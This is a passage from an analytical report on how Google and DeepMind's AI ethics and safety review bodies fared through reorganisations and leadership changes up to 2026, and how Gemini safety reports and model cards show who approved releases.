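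The promised board took about two years to convene. In October 2017 DeepMind launched a separate unit, Ethics and Society, to study the effects of AI. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had convened in early 2016, but that its members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown.

Without a list of members or any minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the board did useful work or hardly met. Nor can they tell whether it ended because it lost a leader, because of a reorganisation, or because it gradually stopped meeting. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether committees last, but it shows that a company can promise a review body and never explain what became of it.

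DeepMind's leaders also wanted more legal independence. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter. As DeepMind's owner, Google could refuse the change. Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout this period, so a change of leader does not explain the failure.

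Legal independence would have mattered for review because a parent company can close an internal committee at any time. To close a body with its own legal standing, Google might have had to break or renegotiate an agreement, which is slower and harder to do quietly.

### The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind founded a health unit in February 2016 to build tools for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. Streams did not use AI at the time, but it used NHS patients' records, and many people were uneasy about a Google-owned company handling them.

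DeepMind announced a panel of nine independent reviewers when it announced its health unit. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose all nine. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), none had worked with him before, but the reviewers still thought the selection process was too informal.

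The panel had unusual freedom. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could talk freely to the press. They had a yearly budget of £50,000 for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval. When they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind covered the difference. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised this arrangement in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies to copy it. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, a 2017 academic critique, called the panel a step towards self-regulation. Both descriptions are fair, because the reviewers could investigate and publish almost anything, but they made recommendations and DeepMind decided what to do about them.

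The panel's first report came out in July 2017, during a dispute over patient records that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind for testing the Streams app. Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. The panel had commissioned its own legal opinion, a security test and a usability study of the app. The usability study found, among other things, that clinicians couldn't operate the screen while wearing surgical gloves.

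A year later, the same panel checked what had changed. DeepMind had published its contracts with two more NHS trusts, dealt with the security weaknesses and set up an advisory group of more than 50 patients and carers. An outside expert hired by the panel thought DeepMind had become a leader in its field at involving the public. This is good evidence that advisory reviewers can change what a company does, since the panel had published its criticisms and then checked whether DeepMind had acted on them.

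In 2017 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel complained that DeepMind did not explain its relationship to Google clearly enough. In its 2018 report, the panel wrote that the explanation was "as conspicuous by its absence now, as then".

In their first report, the reviewers also proposed three-year terms for members, with no more than a third leaving in any year and no chair serving more than two years in a row. They worried that people without a generous employer could not afford to do so much unpaid work, and DeepMind agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year. By June 2018, three of the nine members were handing over to successors, and Huppert was stepping down as chair under the two-year limit.

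The panel had meanwhile written 12 principles on matters such as privacy, transparency and reasonable profit. DeepMind agreed that the reviewers would judge it against these principles every year, so new reviewers would have a written standard to work from as well as experienced colleagues. This was close to the mix of overlapping members and fixed procedure that the research on turnover supports. But DeepMind's head of applied AI, a post Suleyman held, had the final say over new members, so the company could have chosen friendlier reviewers over time, though there is no sign that it did.

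A reorganisation closed the panel. On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, which had the scale to bring the app to more hospitals. They promised that the NHS would keep control of patient data, but did not mention the reviewers. Five months earlier, King (2018) had written in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Research Professional News reported that the Streams team's move to Google would end the panel.

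The company explained that the panel was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and that the unit was becoming part of something global (BIIA, *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*). Nine people chosen for their knowledge of British healthcare might not have suited a worldwide business, so this is a sensible reason to change the panel. But it is a weaker reason to close it, since Google could have added members from other countries.

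More members would probably not have saved the panel, because the reorganisation removed the whole body. The panel did not lack people or experience, as it had already begun to replace a third of its members in an orderly way. It may have continued for a few more months, since Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* still reported its end as news in April 2019.

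The panel closed before it could carry out a second yearly check against its 12 principles. The work it had been reviewing continued at Google Health UK, which took over Streams and its team, as Royal Free London told its patients in September 2019.

### The advisory council that lasted about a week

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders to advise the whole company on AI. Its members included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to serve for one year and meet four times, starting in April.

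Google's AI ethics council was to have eight members and discuss subjects such as military uses of AI, its value to authoritarian states and algorithms that treat some groups worse than others. Google cancelled it after just over a week, in response to an outcry over several of its members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Much of the outcry was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whose positions on transgender rights many Google employees opposed. Google said that the council could not work as intended in the climate of the time and that the company would start again.

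The council is the clearest case of a body failing because people rejected its members. No leader had left and there had been no reorganisation. The council had not yet done any work, so there was nothing to hand on.

A larger council might have been even more likely to close. If each appointment independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of provoking a protest serious enough to close the council, the chance of at least one such protest would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, with eight members and 56% with 16. Extra members could still help if critics mainly wanted a better balance of views, but not if they thought one person's presence discredited everyone else's.

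The protest was possible only because Google had published the names. DeepMind's ethics board never faced one like it because nobody outside knew who the members were. Google could reasonably have concluded that naming reviewers is risky, and that may be part of why it publishes so few names today, although it has not said so. But keeping names secret does not make the members more suitable. Google could have reduced the risk by consulting its employees and outside researchers before appointing them.

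### The Responsible Innovation team

Google's internal reviews continued without the council. The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which Jen Gennai founded and led, did much of this work, checking projects against the AI Principles Google published in 2018. Its members were employees, unlike the health reviewers. By the end of 2018 Google had completed 100 reviews, with the team handling the first assessments, and some of these had led to changes in research on visual speech recognition, according to WinBuzzer.

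Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or call for a more thorough rework, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Most of the reviews that tested for fairness ended in approval on the condition that developers followed the reviewers' suggestions. Some projects were reviewed many times, including LaMDA, an early chatbot model, which had 11 separate reviews. It is less clear whether developers had to ask for a review. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says that a team "can request" one before launch.

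In one review, according to Google, reviewers of Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes and harmful stereotypes. Google stopped the model from generating people, even for employees testing it. The testers were disappointed, especially because rival models could generate people. Researchers then made 20,000 artificial images of faces and found that an existing filter could reliably catch the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked real. It still decided against a public release in 2022, partly because the model tended to produce people with lighter skin.

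In 2023 reviewers considered photorealistic people again, this time weighing the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and other creators. They agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*.

Google may have relaxed its position because the filters had improved, because competitors had already released similar products, or both. Either way, the standard changed even though Gennai was still in charge. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a good reviewer should revise a decision when the evidence changes. Outsiders would need to see the test results to know whether it had.

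Google had already moved the team in 2022 to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division, which also handles public policy. Google called this a "milestone moment" that would centralise oversight across its products. The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, which suggests the move did not leave the team with less work. But the total does not show how thorough the reviews were, and Google was launching far more AI products that year. It was also merging the reviews into its general process for managing company risks, and some product divisions had their own versions.

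The larger change came in January 2024. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes Gennai's sudden departure and Google's subsequent division of the team of about 30. Roughly 90% moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, and 10% stayed, which would be about three people. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, also left that month for the software company Salesforce.

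Google said that RESIN's work would continue in a stronger form because trust and safety could extend it across the whole company. The claim is plausible. No layoffs were reported, so most of the people who knew how the reviews worked were still at Google, and the larger department may have been better able to enforce their advice. But a spokesperson would not say how the company would handle future reviews. Employees were unsure too, and some questioned whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

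Gennai's departure and the reorganisation happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The departure may have given Google a reason to split the team, or a plan to split it may have prompted the departure. Nobody has named the executive who decided to split the team. That decision changed the team more than the loss of its founder, which a team of 30 should be able to survive if a deputy can take over. Ten more reviewers would have been moved with the others, but a trained successor with a written duty to run the reviews might have made more difference.

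Google has kept some form of review. Its progress report for 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*, describes several layers of oversight across the life of an AI system. But the company has not published enough about individual reviews before and after the split to show whether they became stronger, as it said they would. The same uncertainty applies to its 2026 transfer of roughly 90 responsibility staff from Google DeepMind to global affairs, reported in DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

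## The changes of leadership and reporting lines in 2026

In January 2026 one of the RSC's co-chairs took a new job at Google DeepMind. In August the laboratory got a new head, and later that month staff learned that the team that tests models for dangerous abilities would leave the laboratory. As far as outsiders can tell, Google kept both the RSC and the AGI Safety Council, along with their leaders. The changes mostly affected the executives above the councils and the staff who support the councils.

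| Date in 2026 | Change | Council chairs | Council members | Supporting staff | Executive above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lila Ibrahim moves from chief operating officer to chief AI readiness officer | One RSC co-chair has a different job | No known change | Some may have a new boss | No change |
| 5 August | Demis Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations | No known change | Not known | No known change | New head of the laboratory |
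| 5 August | Google announces that Jeff Dean and other senior researchers are leaving | No known change | Possible losses | No known change | No further change |
| Early September | Google plans to move the responsibility team of about 90 to global affairs | Possibly affects Helen King, the other RSC co-chair | Not known | Probably affected | New division for the team |

In his new post, Hassabis heads the whole laboratory. As far as is publicly known, the post does not include chairing any of the review councils.

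### A new job for one of the RSC's co-chairs

Ibrahim became Google DeepMind's first chief operating officer in April 2018 and its chief AI readiness officer in January 2026, according to Stackforce's career profile *Lila Ibrahim*. The January date comes only from that profile, but *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* (Royle, 2026) also places the promotion in 2026. In August, Royle described Ibrahim as one of the most senior executives left at the laboratory, responsible for helping the world prepare for AI.

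As chief operating officer, Ibrahim had led the governance and ethics staff, along with operations, policy, communications and personnel, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. This probably helped the RSC, because its co-chair could assign more people or hire a specialist if the council found that the assessment of a new model was not thorough enough.

It is unclear which of these teams Ibrahim still leads. The new job seems more focused on the world outside Google. If the governance staff now report to someone else, Ibrahim may still co-chair the RSC but no longer have direct authority over the people who do its work. On the other hand, Ibrahim might have more time for reviews if the new job doesn't include running personnel and communications.

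Google does not seem to have named a new chief operating officer. CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader* reports that the company hired Jasjeet Sekhon, a former Yale professor and chief scientist of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. There is no sign that his job includes safety review.

If Google does appoint a chief operating officer, that person might expect to co-chair the RSC, but Google has no public rule on whether the seat belongs to the office or to Ibrahim personally. Tying the seat to the office would keep the council connected to whoever controls the staff and the budget, while leaving it with Ibrahim would retain her eight years of experience.

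In March 2026, Google DeepMind's website still described Ibrahim as chief operating officer and co-chair of the RSC. The job title was about two months out of date by then, and the co-chair role may have been outdated too, so the page is weak evidence that Ibrahim was still co-chairing the council.

The same page listed King and Shane Legg, the leader of the AGI Safety Council, in their existing posts. It is harder to establish whether they still hold them. Both have been central to the laboratory's safety work for years, and journalists were tracking departures that summer, so they would probably have reported it if either had left. But either could have given up a council seat without leaving the company, and outsiders might not have noticed.

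### The handover from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, would lead Google DeepMind as a senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nobody took over the title of chief executive.

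Hassabis had been passing daily responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year before the announcement, according to two people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. The Information, a technology news site, argued that the announcement "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

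Hassabis remains an adviser, which helps continuity because it resembles the overlap between old and new people that does most to preserve a group's standards. Kavukcuoglu, the new head, had been at DeepMind for 13 years and was the lead author of its 2022 account of how an internal committee reviewed AlphaFold. The new head therefore knew how the laboratory's reviews worked, or at least how they had worked four years earlier.

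Accounts differ on whether Hassabis wanted to go. Albergotti's sources said that nobody had forced him out and that he had come to find the role of technology executive unsatisfying. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, contrasted this with a less friendly version, which begins with Hassabis demanding and winning more control after Google's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024. For safety review, the length of the handover matters more than the reason for the departure, and Albergotti's account and The Information's both suggest that the handover was long.

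The new reporting line could matter more. Kavukcuoglu used to answer to Hassabis and now answers only to Pichai, as Constantin noted. If the RSC had wanted to delay a Gemini model in early 2025 and Kavukcuoglu had disagreed, either side could have taken the argument to Hassabis, who ran the laboratory. Since August, Kavukcuoglu has both overseen Gemini's development and run the laboratory. A reviewer who lost an argument with him would have to go to Pichai, who runs all of Google and presumably has less time for the details of a biological weapons test.

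This assumes that disputes follow the ordinary management line, but they may not. Google says it has escalation procedures but has not published who receives the escalated disputes. Hassabis was not neutral either, since a late or disappointing Gemini also reflected badly on him as chief executive. If he had already withdrawn from daily work on the models, the extra level of management may have been mostly a formality by the summer of 2026.

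*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said that Google was partly absorbing Google DeepMind by not appointing another chief executive. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend, and another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

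Kavukcuoglu moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, during the year before the handover, and oversight of Gemini moved too. The engineers saw this as power leaving London. The spokesperson disputed that and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there. Ibrahim moved to London in 2018 to become chief operating officer. If the councils' leaders mostly work there, they are now eight time zones from Kavukcuoglu, the executive they would most need to persuade, though the distance is probably a minor problem for a review council.

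Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the councils or safety review in their messages to employees. Pichai's list of what Kavukcuoglu would oversee also left out the responsibility team, which was still part of the laboratory. These omissions may not mean much, because executives write such messages to reassure staff and investors, and few employees would expect a paragraph on committees. Kavukcuoglu wrote in his own memo that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but also that the laboratory had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

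Google was under pressure to move faster. It had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but Nolan reported in August that the model had missed three release deadlines. A Google executive told Albergotti that people at the company expected the change of management to speed up AI development. That could happen without weakening safety review, for example by giving more computing power to coding or ending arguments over priorities. But reviewers are also most likely to be told that their concerns can wait when a launch has already slipped three times.

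It is now somewhat clearer to outsiders who is accountable for Gemini as a product, because one executive runs the model, the research and the app and reports directly to Google's chief executive. But accountability for safety review is no clearer than before. A reporter who wanted to know who accepted the risk of a new model could reasonably ask Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis, Pichai or the RSC's co-chairs, and each could refer the question to another.

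### Senior departures and the councils' membership

Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to start a company called Discovery Loop. Axios reported that three other prominent researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were joining it. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, had already left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic the same week. According to Constantin, Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

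Any of these people might have belonged to the RSC or to Launch Review. Neither membership list is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many members, if any, either body lost that summer.

A council with rotating members should be able to cope with a few departures if the remaining members have time to train new ones, but time seems to have been short. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long period, and others described burnout. They worked on models, not on review, but the leaders on the councils were presumably under similar pressure to catch up with rivals. Someone who joins a council in such a year may learn its procedures from a document and never hear why an earlier model failed.

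Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years on Google DeepMind's AI safety team. The trigger was an April agreement that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the agreement.

Nolan reported that Turner, a safety researcher, had argued against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. Dean was powerful, but left the company two months later. The RSC might seem a more obvious place to take such an objection, since it reviews collaborations against Google's AI Principles, but it is unclear whether it reviewed the agreement or whether a government cloud contract would fall within its powers.

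Even if the RSC did review it, the standard had changed in February 2025, when Google removed from the AI Principles its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The same council members would have had an explicit reason to object to some military contracts in 2024 but not in 2026. The removal is stronger evidence of a break in continuity than any of the departures, because outsiders can compare the two texts and because it happened while Hassabis, Ibrahim, King and Legg were all in their old posts.

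Google revised the Frontier Safety Framework separately, so dropping the promise on weapons would not by itself change how reviewers judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In late August, Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move the laboratory's responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES reported that Google had scheduled the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation. These reports were published beforehand and describe Google's plan, so it is less certain that everything happened on schedule.

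The team works on many of the same risks as the framework. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised the *Journal*'s report, says that the team studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, and tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. The test results therefore probably help to decide whether a model has reached the CCL for those risks. If the testing got worse, a council could follow its procedure fully and still approve a dangerous model because the evidence was poor.

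Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to what the Gemini developers were doing. With less access, they might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES also reported concerns about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Several people asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, and the company refused.

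Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

It is hard to tell how widely the team shared these fears. The employees were anonymous, and people unhappy about a reorganisation are more likely to discuss it with a journalist. The transfer requests are better evidence than the comments, since asking to change jobs carries some risk. Google's refusal may have helped continuity in the short run, because letting everyone who asked stay behind could have broken up an experienced team. But if the same people resign instead, Google loses them altogether, and its rivals would be glad to hire them.

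Despite the complaint about independence, the team should become more independent in one respect. While it was in the laboratory, its members reported ultimately to the same executive as the people trying to release Gemini, and a tester who delayed a launch might have worried about a promotion. In another division, the testers' pay and careers should depend less on whether the model comes out on time. Banks separate risk managers from traders for much the same reason.

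But banks do not usually put those risk managers in the lobbying department. Global affairs staff try to persuade governments that Google is behaving well. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some lonely users more isolated, developers might dislike the finding because it would mean more work. A policy executive might dislike it because a regulator could ask for it, or because the company had just told lawmakers that its chatbot was safe for teenagers. The move therefore replaces one conflict of interest with another. Which is worse probably depends on the subject being studied. A private test of whether a model can help with chemical weapons is unlikely to embarrass the policy staff, while a publishable study of psychological harm easily could.

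The complaint about access seems stronger. Suppose developers change a model's training to make it better at finding bugs in code. A tester who works alongside them may hear about this months before the release, guess that the model will also be better at finding security holes, and write a new test for that. A tester in another division may receive the finished model and run last year's tests, which it passes. The review has become worse, even though nobody has hidden anything or broken a rule.

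Google could prevent much of this by giving the team a written right to see early versions of models and training plans, and it may have done so internally. Its public statement did not mention access, which was one of the staff's main concerns. The refusal of transfers also suggests that the company did not plan to keep many team members in the laboratory to maintain contact.

Disputes over access could also take longer to resolve. While the team was in Google DeepMind, the head of the laboratory could order a developer to share a training plan with a tester. After the move, the lowest-ranking executive over both is probably Pichai. Most requests would not need to reach him, because the people involved have worked together and will answer each other's messages. That goodwill would be lost as those people leave, since a developer who joined in 2027 would have no particular reason to help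 a stranger from global affairs.

### Who works for the councils

The move may also have taken away the councils' own staff. In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an *AGI Safety Manager* to "manage the operation of our AGI Safety Council". The post was in the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which also prepared the RSC's assessments in 2023, so one team seems to have supported both councils.

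The public accounts of the move do not list that team among the 90. Its name and work suggest that it was probably included, but this is a guess. If it did move, people in one division now prepare the papers for councils in another. The councils could still work well this way, since parliamentary committees and company boards often rely on staff who report to somebody else. But whoever manages the staff decides how many of them work on a review and for how long, and neither Ibrahim nor Legg would probably control that.

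The reports do not mention King, who as vice president for responsibility would be the natural leader of the responsibility team that moved. If King led the team and moved with it, one of the RSC's co-chairs now works outside Google DeepMind, which might be useful because the council would have a leader who does not answer to Kavukcuoglu. If King stayed, the RSC kept a co-chair in the laboratory, but one who had just lost most of a department. King might also have had no authority over these 90 people.

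The AGI Safety Council is probably less exposed to these changes than the RSC, because the teams that research AGI safety seem to have stayed in the laboratory. Legg could still ask them for an analysis without going through another division. The RSC depends more on standard assessments that someone has to prepare in advance.

### The opposite decision in 2024

Google had moved responsibility staff in the other direction less than two and a half years earlier. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research, the company's other main research organisation, would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google Research's teams that built large models also moved to Google DeepMind, so that one organisation would do all of that work.

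Google had recently moved some other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai wrote that the changes would create clearer responsibility and accountability "at every level" and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. Google was also standardising the requirements for launching AI features and spending more on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

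The argument in 2024 for having testers near developers was nearly the same as the one that worried employees made in 2026. Testers who are nearby learn about problems sooner and can still influence the design. In 2026 Google argued instead for bringing the responsibility teams closer to each other, which also has advantages. Teams that test different products can share methods and avoid duplicating work, and a weakness that one team finds in the Gemini app may also exist in Google's search engine.

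The same person can't easily work close to both the developers and all the other testers. A company could reasonably put closeness to developers first in 2024 and closeness to other testers first in 2026. Perhaps the tests had become standard enough to run from anywhere, or Google's models were now in so many products that coordination had become the harder problem. In its reported statement, Google gave neither reason and did not explain what would replace the contact with developers that Pichai had thought worth a reorganisation.

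A less flattering explanation is that staff moved to whichever part of Google was gaining power. Teams joined the laboratory in 2024, when Hassabis was gaining control, and the responsibility team was due to leave in 2026, about a month after he handed the laboratory over. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a reorganisation of this size may have been in preparation long before August. It is also unclear how many of the 90 arrived in 2024.

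The team may not stay in global affairs for long either, since Google broke up RESIN while it was housed there. Frequent moves are disruptive even when each one makes sense, because testers have to relearn which developer to ask about a training run and developers have to relearn which tester to warn. Like the groups in the turnover experiments, Google's staff could keep following the old arrangement and send a warning to someone who no longer handles it.

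### Whether review stayed steady

The evidence that review stayed steady is strongest for the most senior people. Ibrahim was still at the laboratory in August, and there is no report that King or Legg left. Kavukcuoglu had a long handover and knew the review process. Google had published version 3.1 of the framework in April, and the August announcements did not change the framework's rule that someone must accept a model's remaining risk before release.

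The councils' survival through 2026 is weak evidence that committees withstand changes of leadership. The usual argument for committees is that they can survive the loss of a leader, but neither council is known to have lost one. If Ibrahim, King and Legg all kept their seats, a system of three named safety officers would have survived the year equally well. Losing two of the three in the same month would be a harder test, and the councils are not publicly known to have faced it.

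Hassabis's departure from daily management is a better test, since it removed the executive above the councils. The change should have made little difference if the RSC's influence came from a written procedure, but if it came from a chief executive who cared about the subject and listened to the co-chairs, the RSC may have lost much of its power even if it kept all its members. Albergotti listed preventing catastrophic harm from AI among Hassabis's passions. That doesn't mean Kavukcuoglu cares less, but the councils' authority should not depend on how much the person in charge cares, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

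The argument that the councils kept their names but lost substance rests mainly on what happened to the responsibility team. Moving 90 people who test models and study their effects is a large change to the evidence that reviewers receive, and the calculation for a reorganisation suggests that extra council members would not have prevented it. The staff know the work and their predictions about access are plausible, but they made them before the move. Nobody has publicly identified a test that Google dropped or a danger that it missed as a result.

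The councils probably survived, but the system around them became somewhat weaker. The move seems more likely to have harmed access than helped it, and it could increase or reduce independence. The change of chief executive probably mattered less than the headlines implied, because much of it had already happened.

These causes will be difficult to separate later. The handover and the planned transfer were about a month apart, and both came while Google was racing to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google's testing became less thorough in the autumn of 2026, the new reporting line, the loss of contact with developers or the pressure to release could explain it. If testing improved, the cause might be the combined team, or better tools that the staff would have built anyway.

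It is unclear whether the RSC and the AGI Safety Council have met since September, or who has chaired them. Google DeepMind last described the RSC in detail in December 2025, when it wrote that the council monitored emerging risks across teams and reviewed ethics and safety assessments. That was a month before Ibrahim changed jobs and nine months before the planned transfer. Google could remove much of the doubt, without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone misuse a model, by publishing the names of the current chairs, the number of meetings since the move, and the division in which the councils' staff now work.

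## What Gemini releases show about who approved them

For a major Gemini release, Google publishes an announcement, a model card (a short document on how developers built and tested the model) and sometimes a longer report on severe risks. Outsiders can check when Google published each one and how it described its decision to release the model. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, before the August 2026 handover, and Gemini 4 Argon came out that autumn, after it. Google was criticized over the release before these two, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

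### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A week earlier, an unnamed Google spokesperson had called the missing report "forthcoming".

A card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager" and "worrisome". A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston replied that Google might never publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, which developers train further for jobs such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

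Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google released the series and published the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. By then the public had been using 2.5 Pro for nearly three months.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter alleging that Google had broken the safety commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A headline on Fortune's *Google DeepMind* page summed up their accusation as a "breach of trust". Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

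Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a release. Google treated the March version as a preview. Developers change previews often, which is a reason to delay a long report that could soon be out of date. But people with bad intentions could use the preview too, and Google was already advertising it as its most capable model. Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, required a governance body's approval only before general availability, so even a model that had reached a CCL might have gone out as a preview without that approval.

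Google does not seem to have named anyone accountable for the delay. Tulsee Doshi, Google's director and head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the card was missing because Google considered the release "experimental". Unnamed spokespeople gave other explanations that month, and the technical report lists a shared email address for correspondence. Fortune illustrated the lawmakers' accusation with a photograph of Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, but the framework did not make him or anyone else responsible for publishing a safety report on time.

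It is also unclear what went wrong. Perhaps the testers finished before the launch and only the report was late, which would be poor transparency but not necessarily poor review. Or Google may have launched the model before the tests were complete, which would be much worse. A dated statement from the RSC that it had seen the results would have helped settle the question.

The RSC probably reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google told the OECD in April 2025 that the council's decisions informed releases. The model had reached the alert threshold for the cyber CCL, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so under version 2.0 of the framework a council or similar body should have approved a response plan for it. Even if the RSC did both, that would not make it responsible for a late document.

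### Gemini 3 Pro, before the handover

Google published the card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates it to 18 November 2025, the day of the release, and the framework report came out the same month. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind also promised more essential information than earlier cards had given.

Hassabis ran the laboratory throughout 2025, and there is no sign that the leaders of the two councils changed, so the delay and the improvement happened under much the same people. Public criticism is a more likely cause of the improvement than a change in committee membership.

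The framework report covers the four kinds of severe risk in version 3.0: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as an exploratory area. Google DeepMind found that the model had reached no CCL and concluded that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment".

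That "we" could be the RSC, Launch Review, the testing staff or the company as a whole. The sentence cites the framework's criteria for accepting risk as the basis for the decision but doesn't identify who applied them.

Classifying Gemini 3 Pro as below every CCL may have been a more important decision than approving its release. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced in September that it would review safety cases before external launches "when relevant CCLs are reached". Once someone had decided that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of them, that promise no longer applied. The people who classify a model can therefore have as much influence as the people who approve its release, and they may not be the same people. For CBRN risks, Google DeepMind described the classification as a "holistic, expert-led decision".

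The cyber results show how much judgement goes into deciding whether a model has reached a CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tests, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It met the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the CCL. That seems reasonable given the 13 failures, but the decision would be harder if a later model solved four of the 13.

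The standard for CBRN risks had also changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did significantly better than earlier models on a set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it was below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

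This may well be right. A model can answer more biology questions without being more useful to someone trying to make a weapon, and experts who questioned Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time. But it means reviewers were applying a different standard within months, with no known change in who led them. This is a clearer break in the continuity of review than anything visible in the August handover.

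One or more outside groups used their own methods to test an earlier version of the model, which Google DeepMind judged close enough to the final one. Google DeepMind wrote that their findings "informed the CCL determination". For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. The report calls them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were.

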